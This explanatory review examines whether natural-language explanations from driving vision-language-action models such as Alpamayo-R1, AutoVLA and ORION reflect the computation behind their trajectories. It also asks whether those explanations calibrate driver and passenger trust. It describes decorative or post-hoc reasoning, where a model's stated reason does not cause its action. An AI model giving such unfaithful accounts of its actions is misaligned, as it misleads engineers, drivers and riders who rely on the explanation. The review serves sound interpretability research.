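# Explanations from multimodal autonomous systems: are they faithful, and do they calibrate human trust?

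## What would make an explanation faithful, and trust well placed?

An explanation from an autonomous system, such as a car or a robot, states why the system acted as it did, usually in ordinary language. Systems that combine cameras, other sensors and a language model can now produce explanations while they operate, and researchers often study them in automated driving. They ask whether the stated reason reflects the computation that produced the action, and whether hearing the reason helps a person leave the system in control when it is right and step in when it is wrong.

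One example can illustrate both questions. A car approaches a crossing, its driving model generates the sentence "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", and the car brakes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) give this sentence in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* and interpret it as implying both that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing.

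The software is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes in images, text and often the vehicle's recent motion, and it outputs language and an action. *Training Cars to Reason* describes one such model, Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, which receives two seconds of video from each of four cameras, text commands and a record of the car's recent position and rotation. It outputs a passage of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and the car's planned path for the next 6.4 seconds, called a trajectory. A trajectory is a list of points, each giving where the car should be at a certain moment.

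To compare two trajectories, researchers commonly use the average displacement error (ADE). They measure the distance between the two points that belong to the same moment and average over all T moments:

ADE(a, b) = (1/T) · Σ ‖aₜ − bₜ‖

If a braking path falls 1, 3, 6 and 10 metres behind a steady-speed path at four successive moments, the ADE between them is the average of those gaps, 5 metres. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, follow convention and use ADE to score a model's path against an expert's. Manalu and colleagues compare two paths from the same model, before and after a change to its input. Here a large ADE means that the change moved the plan a long way, but it doesn't show whether the car drives well.

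### Four things the sentence can get right

The sentence is grounded if its statements about the scene are true, which here means that a pedestrian is entering the crossing. It is consistent with the action if the trajectory matches the manoeuvre it names, in this case slowing down. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the braking. It is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing.

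The terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" come from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They write that many researchers confuse the two, which they consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the program used that reason. In such a case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

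Anyone with a recording of the drive can check grounding and consistency. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) measures both. It checks consistency against physical thresholds. For example, a stated stop counts as performed only if the planned speed ends below 0.5 metres per second. It scores grounding by dividing the number of objects the text mentions correctly by the number that are either mentioned or relevant. If a car ahead also matters at the crossing, the pedestrian sentence scores one half, although every word of it is true. This measure is stricter than grounding in the plain sense because it penalises omissions as well as errors.

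Small changes to the example show that an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the crossing is empty, but the model mistakes a life-size figure on a bus-shelter poster for a person, and the car brakes because of it. The sentence is now false about the world, but it matches the manoeuvre and is faithful to the computation, including the mistake. A passenger looking at a phone will probably find it plausible, but a driver watching the empty crossing will not.

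If a real pedestrian is present but the trajectory holds its speed, an explanation that says the car is braking for the pedestrian is grounded but inconsistent with the car's action. It is convincing until the car fails to slow. It is also unfaithful, since it cannot be a true account of how the car came to brake if the car does not brake. Foutter and colleagues make the general point that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

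The troublesome variant is a car that brakes only because its speed was already falling, perhaps for a bend. The pedestrian is there, the car slows as described, and the explanation is as convincing as before, so three of the four properties hold. But the planner has only continued a trend, and the car would have driven on at the same crossing if it had approached at a steady speed. A faithful explanation would be "speed has been falling for two seconds, so it will go on falling", which few people would accept as a good reason for anything a car does near a crossing.

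This variant has a long history in imitation learning, which trains a model to copy recorded human driving. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a model whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake only when the light is on. An otherwise identical model that cannot see the dashboard attends to pedestrians and drives well. The paper also reports an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a near-photorealistic video game, in which a driving model given its own past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one without them. But when driving in the game, the model with past positions covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

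The problem persists in recent systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of it, including models that learn to infer from the speed reading that a stopped car will stay stopped, and describes them all as a persistent hazard. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues found language-equipped planners whose plans relied on speed and history, with the written reasoning as a by-product.

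### Why a test has to change something

A recording of the crossing contains the pedestrian, the sentence, the falling speed and the braking together, so it cannot show which of the first three caused the braking. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful either, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. For a similar reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject answer keys written by people, which reflect what the model should have considered.

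A reasoning trace does not cause a model's action merely because the model writes it first. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about reasoning that precedes an answer. Foutter and colleagues show that even perfect grounding and consistency do not establish that the trace causes the action, since a model can produce flawless traces while computing the action along a route that bypasses them.

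The remaining test is to intervene by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the trajectory changes. Foutter and colleagues base their strictest definition of faithfulness on this test. If a researcher replaces the stated decision "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, and no other path from the camera images to the action may restore the original plan.

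The tests began with language models that only answer questions. According to Mayumu and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can follow a spurious cue that the stated rationale does not reveal. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. Cutting it short changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Researchers still use these four tests, for instance on speech and sound in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) and across languages in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026).

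At the crossing, interventions distinguish three cars that look identical on the recording. All three detect the pedestrian, are slowing, generate the same sentence and brake.

| Change, with the other inputs held fixed | Car whose braking depends on the sentence | Car whose braking depends on the pedestrian in the images, with no effect from the sentence | Car whose braking depends on its falling speed |
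|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the sentence with "the crossing is clear, so I will keep my speed" | No longer brakes | Still brakes | Still brakes |
| Erase the pedestrian from the images and let the model write a new sentence | No longer brakes | No longer brakes | Still brakes |
| Replace the record of falling speed with a steady one | Still brakes | Still brakes | No longer brakes |

The car that brakes for the pedestrian has decorative reasoning, meaning that the content of its text has no effect on its action. Whether its explanation is faithful depends on the definition. The strict definition of Foutter and colleagues requires the decision to depend on the text, so the explanation fails. It could pass under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition because it names what caused the braking. Lanham and colleagues also allow that reasoning produced after the conclusion is fixed may still be faithful,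 although it can go wrong in more ways. The explanation lets a listener correctly predict that this car will brake for the next pedestrian, but the same explanation from the car that follows its own speed would support a false prediction. Editing the images can distinguish the two cars, while editing the text cannot.

In actual models, the trajectory probably depends somewhat on the text, somewhat on the images and a good deal on recent motion. Jacovi and Goldberg expected such mixed cases and argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. They proposed judging how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, a driving model's explanations might be dependable at crossings in daylight but worthless when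 it merges onto a motorway.

Faithfulness also differs from usefulness to the model. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning "functional" when it improves performance, but a model that drives better after writing its reasons may still not act on them.

### Trust and reliance

Research on how people treat imperfect automation is much older than VLAs. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the car in control as it nears the crossing. Lee and See separate the two because trust alone doesn't determine reliance. A driver may trust the system but lack the time to switch it on, or doubt it but leave it on because the workload is heavy.

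Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. When trust exceeds capability, people tend to rely on the system where it is wrong. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after a navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. When trust falls short of capability, people reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

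Trust should match a car's capability in each situation, not just on average. A car might brake for nearly every pedestrian in daylight but miss one in five on wet nights. A driver whose trust stays at the same middling level could be right about the car overall, yet trust it too little in daylight and too much on wet nights. In Lee and See's terms, this driver's trust lacks resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and temporal specificity, which is how closely it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. An explanation given with each manoeuvre could in principle improve both, provided it differs noticeably when the car is about to fail.

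Lee and See also say that people base trust on a system's record of performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. The pedestrian sentence describes the process, and if the description is false, trust can go wrong in a predictable way. Suppose a driver hears the sentence at ten crossings, and each time the car that merely continues its own speed trend happens to be slowing already. The driver concludes that it brakes for pedestrians. At the next crossing, the car arrives at a steady speed, and the driver hears the same sentence and waits for it to brake, but it doesn't.

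An explanation can improve reliance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the program works, but users make better decisions because they trust the answer only when the highlights look sensible. Similarly, a car would be safer to supervise if its explanations became clumsy whenever its plan was bad. Good reliance in an experiment is therefore no evidence that the explanations are faithful. A faithful explanation may also fail to improve reliance if the driver finds it baffling or can't read it in time.

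### The driver and the passenger

How a person can use an explanation depends on their role in the vehicle. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the human's role at Levels 0 to 2 as "you drive, you monitor". PAVE's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2026) says this person is driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. Tesla's FSD Supervised, for example, steers, accelerates and brakes all the way to the destination, while *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the driver as watching continuously and staying ready to take over immediately.

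The sentence about the pedestrian bears on a decision the supervising driver must make within seconds. At this crossing, the driver needs to know whether the pedestrian is there and whether the car will slow. The sentence's faithfulness matters later, when the driver uses the car's behavior here to predict what it will do at a crossing that looks different.

Level 3, or conditional automation, is more difficult because the person may be watching a film but must still take over on request. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) imagines a car asking its driver to look up at some roadworks. The driver glances at the road and replies "I'm ready", but the glance may show understanding or mere compliance. Feng also notes that a person can be willing to hand over control but unable to take it back, and that plausible wording can raise or lower confidence without changing the system's competence.

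NHTSA describes riding with an engaged Level 4 or 5 system as "system drives, you ride". A rider in one of Waymo's driverless taxis can tap a button to have the car pull over, or contact support, according to Waymo's *In-car features*, but Axios (2026) warns riders not to touch the steering wheel or other driving controls. A passenger who doubts the pedestrian sentence therefore cannot brake. Their reliance consists of larger and rarer choices, such as whether to book the ride, end it early or book another. During the ride, the sentence can mainly change how they feel, and not always for the better. Some of the blind and low-vision participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) found constant commentary stressful or patronising, and felt that information they could not act on reminded them of their exclusion.

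## How does a driving model produce its explanation?

A driving model uses the same camera images to produce both a path and a sentence, such as a braking trajectory and an explanation that mentions the pedestrian at the crossing. In some designs the text cannot influence the path, while in most current ones it can but is not guaranteed to.

### A text generator attached to a driving network

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues used separate networks for driving and explaining. They first trained a controller to predict a car's acceleration and change of course from its current speed and dashcam frames. Then they froze the controller and trained a text generator to describe each manoeuvre and give a reason for it. The generator received information from the controller but passed none back, so its text could not change how the car drove.

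The controller gives more weight to some parts of the image than to others. It divides the view into 240 regions, describes region i by a vector xᵢ, and passes on the weighted sum

y = Σ αᵢxᵢ

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A region with zero weight has no effect on the driving, so the map of weights, called an attention map, shows which parts of the scene could have affected the manoeuvre.

Kim and colleagues call an explanation "introspective" if it is based on the system's internal state, and a "rationalization" if it justifies the behaviour after the fact. They built two introspective versions and one rationalizing version. The first introspective version generates text directly from the image features as the controller weighted them. The second has its own attention map αʲ, and training penalises differences from the controller's map αᶜ in proportion to Σ αᶜᵢ log(αᶜᵢ / αʲᵢ), which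 is zero when the two maps agree. The rationalizing version also has its own map, but no such penalty. All three receive the controller's predicted acceleration and course, so even the rationalizing version generates its justification for a specific manoeuvre.

In one clip, the controller attended to the vehicle ahead. The introspective versions produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalizing version attributed the manoeuvre to a right turn.

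Three human judges rated each version's explanations for 250 clips. A majority accepted 165 explanations from the version with the penalty, 160 rationalizations, and 156 explanations from the version that used the controller's attention directly. These gaps are too small to rank the three versions, but using the controller's attention directly clearly brought no large gain in plausibility. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where a stop sign could be, which may confuse the text generator.

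### What the planner receives

Current designs usually give both jobs to one language model. It works on a sequence of tokens, units that can stand for part of a word, a patch of an image or a small movement, and it computes each new token from those before it. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, use the most direct arrangement. They added 2,048 short movements, each a small change in position and heading, to the language model's vocabulary. The model outputs a passage of reasoning followed by a string of movements, and it chooses each token with probability

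p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, C, I, S)

For a movement token, the earlier tokens x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ include the reasoning. C is the camera images, I is the navigation instruction, and S is the car's speed, acceleration and past actions. The path may depend on any of these inputs, and the formula does not prioritize the reasoning.

AutoVLA also has a fast mode for simple scenes, in which it outputs a short fixed phrase instead of reasoning, then the movements. Training on such examples teaches the model to plan from C, I and S alone. It presumably keeps that ability when it writes its reasons first, so a fluent trace can precede a path that does not depend on it.

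*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower connection between text and path. Its language model answers questions about the scene, its recent history and the right action, then produces a single planning token from which a separate planner generates the trajectory. The answers can therefore affect the path only through the token. But the token also draws directly on the images and the history, so it could carry a good plan without using the answers. The order of training encourages this. According to the supplementary material, the model spends an entire training stage learning to plan without questions and answers, and only afterwards trains on both together.

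The same supplement prints sample conversations from two scenes in which the model gives almost the same reason for slowing down, that a pedestrian is crossing the street. In one of these scenes, the model's own list of critical objects contains only a stationary car. This could be a mistake in preparing the figure, or the model's explanation could have little connection to the scene.

Some systems pass a decision to the planner without the reason for it. Fu and colleagues describe how Senna uses a language model to output a manoeuvre, such as "turn left", which guides a conventional planner. If the model writes "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing" but the planner receives only "slow down", the path would be the same even if the pedestrian did not exist.

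In *OmniDrive*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions and answers generated from both actual and simulated trajectories. Fu and colleagues report that OmniDrive also predicts its path as text. In a question-and-answer format, the order of the questions matters because an explanation requested after the path cannot have affected it.

The two routes can also run at different times. In *AutoMoT* (2026), reasoning and action share information at every layer of the network but run at different frequencies. A driving path computed between two reasoning updates would have to rely on text about a slightly earlier scene.

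### From images to path in Alpamayo-R1

*Reasoning-VLA* (2025) divides most existing models into those that generate action tokens one by one and those that refine random noise or hidden states into a continuous path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) does the first in training and the second on the road. It arranges its data in the order

[images, recent motion, reasoning, trajectory]

with each part conditioned on everything before it. The images become tokens, about 160 for a small frame, and the language model adds a reasoning trace of some 40 tokens. NVIDIA calls the trace a "chain of causation" because it is meant to link a driving decision to its causes. It can be a single sentence, though many of the printed examples run to two or three.

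A second network, the action expert, then produces the path. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in small steps:

a ← a + δ · v(a, o, reasoning)

Here, *a* is a list of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, *o* is the images and recent motion, *v* is the correction that the expert computes, and *δ* is the step size, 0.1 by default. After ten steps, a simple model of vehicle motion converts the list into the trajectory's 64 points, spaced a tenth of a second apart.

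The expert gets o and the reasoning from internal states that the language model stored while processing them. NVIDIA wants the stated decision to condition or control the path directly, but an expert that ignored the text would also fit the equation. The expert could also get visual details that the text leaves out, because the language model computes its state at a word such as "pedestrian" partly from the images.

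During training, the language model also learns to write the path, as 128 tokens that follow the reasoning. NVIDIA argues that this shared format couples explanations tightly to behaviour. On the road, however, writing those tokens would take 222 milliseconds, while the expert needs about 9, so the car follows the expert's path. Training also prevents the expert's errors from adjusting the language model, so the network that writes the reasoning learns from a path that the car will not follow.

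NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) describes a successor with the same arrangement of a language model (8.2 billion parameters) and an action expert (2.3 billion). Its images cover only the last 0.4 seconds, while its record of the car's own motion covers about 1.6 seconds, with 16 points at ten per second. A falling speed is probably easier to extract from the motion record than from the images, so the model could use the shortcut of braking because the car was already slowing.

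### Reasons written after the event

A model learns to write reasons by imitating ones that people or other models wrote, usually with information about what the car did next.

| Training text | Who writes the reasons | What the writer knows about the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| BDD-X, the dataset of Kim and colleagues | Online workers, asked to imagine that they are driving instructors | The whole video, which they can rewind |
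| AutoVLA's reasoning data, from Zhou and colleagues | A larger vision-language model | The driver's true action, given as a hint |
| Chat-B2D, the dataset for *ORION* | A larger vision-language model | The car's next speed and direction decisions |
| Chain of Causation, the dataset for *Alpamayo-R1* | Human annotators and vision-language models such as GPT-5 | The next six seconds, although causes must come from the previous two |

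Zhou and colleagues give the model the true action because doing so greatly reduces nonsensical explanations. But a model that is given a decision and asked for reasons will tend to produce some, whether or not they influenced the driver. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2018, describing their 26,000 annotations as observers' rationalizations and noting that nobody can obtain a human account of what the controller was "thinking".

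The labelling procedure for Alpamayo-R1 addresses one part of this by keeping annotators from citing future events as causes. Suppose a recorded driver slows for a pedestrian, and a cyclist appears three seconds later. An annotator who has watched the whole clip might cite the cyclist as the reason. The procedure therefore sets a keyframe about half a second before the driver starts to slow. The annotator first views only the two seconds before the keyframe and marks whatever might matter, such as the pedestrian and the crossing. The annotator then views the six seconds after it, discards the clip if the driving was unsafe or illegal, and otherwise chooses the driver's first decision after the keyframe. The written reason may cite only things marked in the first viewing, the route and traffic rules. Another annotator checks the result, and experienced auditors review 10 to 20% of the labels.

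People write only about a tenth of the data. Vision-language models write the rest from the video and the car's trajectory. They are told to look for causes in the first two seconds and to use the later footage to identify the decision. This separation is probably weaker than in the human-written data, since it depends on the model following its prompt. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the structured traces scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on cause and effect. GPT-5 did the scoring and agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the structured labels fit the recorded scenes better, but it isn't evidence about the computation of any model trained on them.

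The decision must come from a closed list. Seven entries concern speed, such as following a lead vehicle, yielding to someone with priority, or stopping at a red light. Eight concern steering, such as keeping the lane, nudging around an obstacle, or turning. Each clip gets at most one speed decision and one steering decision. The closed list removes vague advice such as "be cautious" and lets software compare the words with the path.

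Causes come from an open-ended list that covers road users and other objects, traffic lights, signs, road features, lanes, the planned route, and conditions such as weather. The list has no category for the car's own past speed, so the labels will contain few, if any, sentences like "speed has been falling, so it will go on falling". If the path of a model trained on these labels depends on that trend, the model has still learned to attribute the path to something on the road.

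Even a careful label can be wrong about why the recorded driver acted. Suppose the driver slowed because a passenger asked to get out, just as a pedestrian approached the crossing. The annotator sees the pedestrian and the braking and writes that the car is yielding, and this label can pass every check. A correct label still describes the driver rather than the model. Training rewards the model for producing similar words and a similar path in similar scenes, and it could succeed at both through separate computations. *Alpamayo-R1* states that imitation does not explicitly enforce agreement between the stated reasoning and the path, and adds reinforcement-learning rewards to improve that agreement.

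The trained model's output also reads as if it were written in hindsight. In one of the paper's examples, two pedestrians are about to clear the car's path. According to the trace, the car "initially waits for pedestrians to cross" and accelerates after they have gone. The plan may be sound, but the trace describes events that have not happened yet in the same way as things already in view.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

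Written reasoning is slow. It takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needs for each plan, while a version that outputs only a path takes 29 milliseconds in total. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 130 driving methods in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* and found many that shorten the text, write it only in difficult scenes, or replace it with predicted images or internal numerical states. Some of these methods train the model on written reasons but let it drive without writing any.

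One method, OneVL, replaces the written trace with six internal positions, four for visual content and two for language. It scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a version with explicit reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. On those figures, removing the written trace did not lower planning quality and cut the time by about a third.

Tang and colleagues argue that reasoning for driving should be judged by its connection to action, and that a hidden state nobody can read may still be valuable if it helps the car avoid collisions. This seems sound as advice on building a planner, but it leaves a passenger or a crash investigator with nothing to read. Any written explanation would have to be generated from the hidden states or the finished path, which brings back the 2018 arrangement of a text generator attached to a driving network. Tang and colleagues identify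 the same danger in models that do write their reasoning, because when a separate planner produces the action, the written trace may be a rationalization.

### Who the explanations are for

NVIDIA's newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, and the company released its weights in August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. NVIDIA presents its models' explanations mainly as a tool for engineers. In a developer guide, it recommends using them to find difficult cases and to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. That diagnosis requires faithful explanations. If the action expert did not use the explanation, a correct explanation beside a bad path will make the action expert look at fault, even when the fault lies in how the model processed the images.

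The explanation may also come from a model that is not driving. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for compact models that run inside the vehicle, and NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using the teacher's trajectories and traces to evaluate those smaller models. Such a trace can show what the teacher would have done and why that might be sensible, but not what the smaller model computed.

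Alpamayo 2 Super can also label recordings with reasons, by default using the path the car went on to take. For recordings without that path, the developer guide's procedure is to have the model predict one and then feed the prediction back as if it were the observed path. The same model can therefore give one reason before planning and another after receiving its own plan as input. The later reason, a rationalization in Kim and colleagues' sense, is the one that goes into the training data.

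The company's claims about trust are broader. When NVIDIA (2026) launched the Alpamayo family in January, it promised vehicles that "perceive, reason and act with humanlike judgment". In June, NVIDIA claimed in *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) that explanations in ordinary language improve safety auditing and build trust in autonomous vehicles. It gives "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones" as an example of an explanation to developers. An engineer can check that sentence against the recording and the planned path. NVIDIA cites no experiment in which drivers or passengers heard such sentences, so it gives no evidence that their trust would be well placed.

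## Can heat maps or internal features show what the system used?

Researchers can also look for the reason behind a manoeuvre inside the network, by calculating which parts of the image or which internal features affected the plan. These calculations don't imitate human annotators, so they avoid the hindsight in written labels, but they can still misidentify what caused the manoeuvre.

### Gradient maps and attention maps

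A gradient heat map colours each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it would change the output. The output must be a single number, so for a trajectory the researcher has to choose one, such as the planned speed after three seconds. If f is that number and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the heat at the pixel is

hᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel. The gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes, but removing a pedestrian is a large change. Suppose the braking strength is b = min(1, 2p), where p runs from 0 to 1 and measures the evidence for a pedestrian. At p = 0.9 the car already brakes fully, so slightly weaker evidence would not change the braking, and the gradient is zero. The heat map therefore leaves the pedestrian dark, even though removing the pedestrian would cut the braking from 1 to 0.

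An attention map uses weights that the network computes anyway. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each position in the sequence collects information from other positions. The weight on position j is

αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

Here q is a vector computed at the collecting position, kⱼ is a vector computed at position j, and d is the number of entries in each. The layer multiplies each weight by another vector, vⱼ, and passes on the sum. The researcher draws the map by colouring each image patch according to its weight.

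The 2018 controller of Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues had a single attention map, so researchers could rule out any region with zero weight. They can't do this with a deep transformer. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model in Alpamayo-1.5 has 36 layers with 32 sets of attention weights each, which makes 1,152 maps for every position that collects information. An early layer can copy information about a pedestrian into neighbouring patches, and a later map may then give the pedestrian's own patch no weight even though the pedestrian determines the braking. A high weight is also inconclusive, because later layers may not use what the patch contributed. The same limits apply to weights added up by type of input, which Song and colleagues used to compare a planner's attention to its reasoning with its attention to its motion history.

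### Masking the image and scrambling the network

Jinkyu Kim and John Canny addressed the problem of misleading high attention weights in their 2017 paper, *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They trained a network to steer from camera images through an attention map, then masked the attended regions in turn and checked whether the steering changed. Some regions influenced the steering and others were spurious, so they filtered the map to show only the regions that mattered. The test has a weakness, because a blanked-out patch of road looks like nothing in the training data and the network may react to the blank itself.

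*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working down. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from two popular refinements, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the upper layers were random. They still traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would. Such a map would outline a pedestrian neatly and seem plausible to most people even if the network had learned nothing about pedestrians.

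Later work suggested that this test is less decisive than it first appeared. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the failures came from the chosen tasks rather than the maps. In 2023, Binder and colleagues noted that strong signals from the intact lower layers pass through the randomised ones, so even a sound map should keep some resemblance to the original. A map that ignores the weights is still useless as an explanation, but how much a map changes is a poor basis for ranking methods.

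Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, note that heat maps of driving networks also cannot easily show a response to weather, lighting, or the car's own speed, which is not in the image. In one of their planners, the structure of the image-processing layers produced strong heat in the centre of the image, which may have hidden the meaningful signal.

*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) rates heat maps as not faithful and recommends counterfactual images, which are realistic edits that change a scene just enough to reverse the model's decision. In one experiment, the model judged whether a car could turn right, but obstacles on both sides of the road influenced its answer. Of the 20 people who saw counterfactual images, 13 discovered this flaw, compared with none of the 20 who saw no explanations. A newer method, GIFT, has a vision-language model describe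 such changes in words and then tests each candidate explanation with new edits. The explanation "dense traffic in the left lane" scored 47 on a scale from 0 (no causal effect) to 100. GIFT is Kim and Canny's procedure with better masks, and it produces a sentence that has passed a causal test. However, the model in these examples makes a yes-or-no judgement, which is much easier to reverse than a trajectory.

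### Features inside the network

Editing an image shows which part of the scene mattered, but not what the network did with it. To find out, researchers examine activations, the numbers each layer computes. Single activations are hard to interpret. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that this is because a network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, and each coordinate mixes several of them.

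A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It approximates a layer's activations x by a sum of learned directions,

x ≈ Dz

where each column of D is a direction, called a feature, and almost every entry of z is zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most. They can then raise or suppress its entry in z, let the network continue from the altered activations, and observe the new action. This is called steering.

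Motzkus and Bernhard applied the method to two driving planners that produce no language. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, but it lowered the score of the chosen path, which went straight on. The network had registered the possibility of turning left and counted it against going straight. To estimate such influences quickly, they use a gradient:

influence of feature i ≈ (∂f/∂zᵢ) · (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

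where z̄ᵢ is the feature's average value. They then take the most promising features, set each one to its average and rerun the network, which measures the effect directly. One feature for a car ahead turned out to influence the planner's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at lights. A written explanation that cited the traffic light could be true of the scene and still leave out this shortcut. Motzkus and Bernhard also report that suppressing features associated with errors improved driving without retraining.

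Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, compared what activates a feature with how that feature affects driving, using a planner with one camera and no language output. They edited images to turn a light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features responded. Then they amplified those features and measured braking. The two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.172. They describe this as consistent alignment, but chance alone would produce a match about half the time, and the correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation. A feature that responds to pedestrians therefore does not necessarily make the car brake.

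Gagvani and colleagues also found that their planner's features depended heavily on inputs other than the image. When they combined different images, routes and motion histories, about two-thirds of the variation in the features came from route and motion alone. That share depends on the combinations they chose, but the result fits the suspicion that a car's recent speed can dominate its plan.

### Steering robots

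Most feature studies of VLAs concern robot arms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose contribution favours words such as "fast" or "slow", even though the finished model outputs only movements. In OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, fixing the "fast" neurons at a constant value produced on average 27.73% more movement than fixing the "slow" ones. On a physical arm with a different model, fixing the "slow" and "low" neurons changed the motion as expected, but with the "fast" and "high" neurons the motion looked the same as without intervention. Random neurons had little effect, so the meaning of the chosen neurons probably mattered. The models wrote no reasons for their actions, so the researchers could not compare stated reasons with the neurons.

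Features with such general meanings may be the exception. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that most features in OpenVLA and π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, corresponded to memorised stretches of particular training demonstrations. A minority responded to general events such as grasping, and steering those features changed behaviour in line with their meaning across tasks. Even successful steering may not help the robot complete its task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering with a constant push made the robot move higher, but its task success rate was not high.

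In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded whole sets of π0.5's activations during one task, then inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, compared with 52.1% for another model, SmolVLA. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations store a movement towards fixed coordinates, not an idea of the task. But they overwrote the last two layers of the action expert at every step, at all 50 positions that encode the movement. This is close to copying the old movement, so the 99.6% is weaker evidence about what the network represents than it seems.

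Their work on instructions is more informative for explanations. They trained probes, simple linear models that predict a quantity from activations, and these easily recovered the instruction from the VLAs. Yet OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of a set of object-handling tasks with an empty instruction, against 99.2% with the correct one. On tasks where the scene left the goal open, an empty instruction cut success from 98.8% to 12%. The model encoded the instruction in both kinds of task but needed it only on the tasks with an open goal. Similarly, a probe that recovers "pedestrian" from a driving model's activations doesn't establish that the pedestrian caused the braking.

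Sparse autoencoders can also miss information the robot needs to succeed. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 movement positions before decomposing them, the autoencoder reproduced more than 95% of the variation in its input. But when they ran the robot on the reproduced activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

### Driving models that also write reasons

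Findings about language models do not necessarily hold for VLAs, partly because many VLAs combine a transformer with a separate network for actions, as Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues note in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. In two studies, researchers have intervened inside Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which have this design and also write reasons for their actions.

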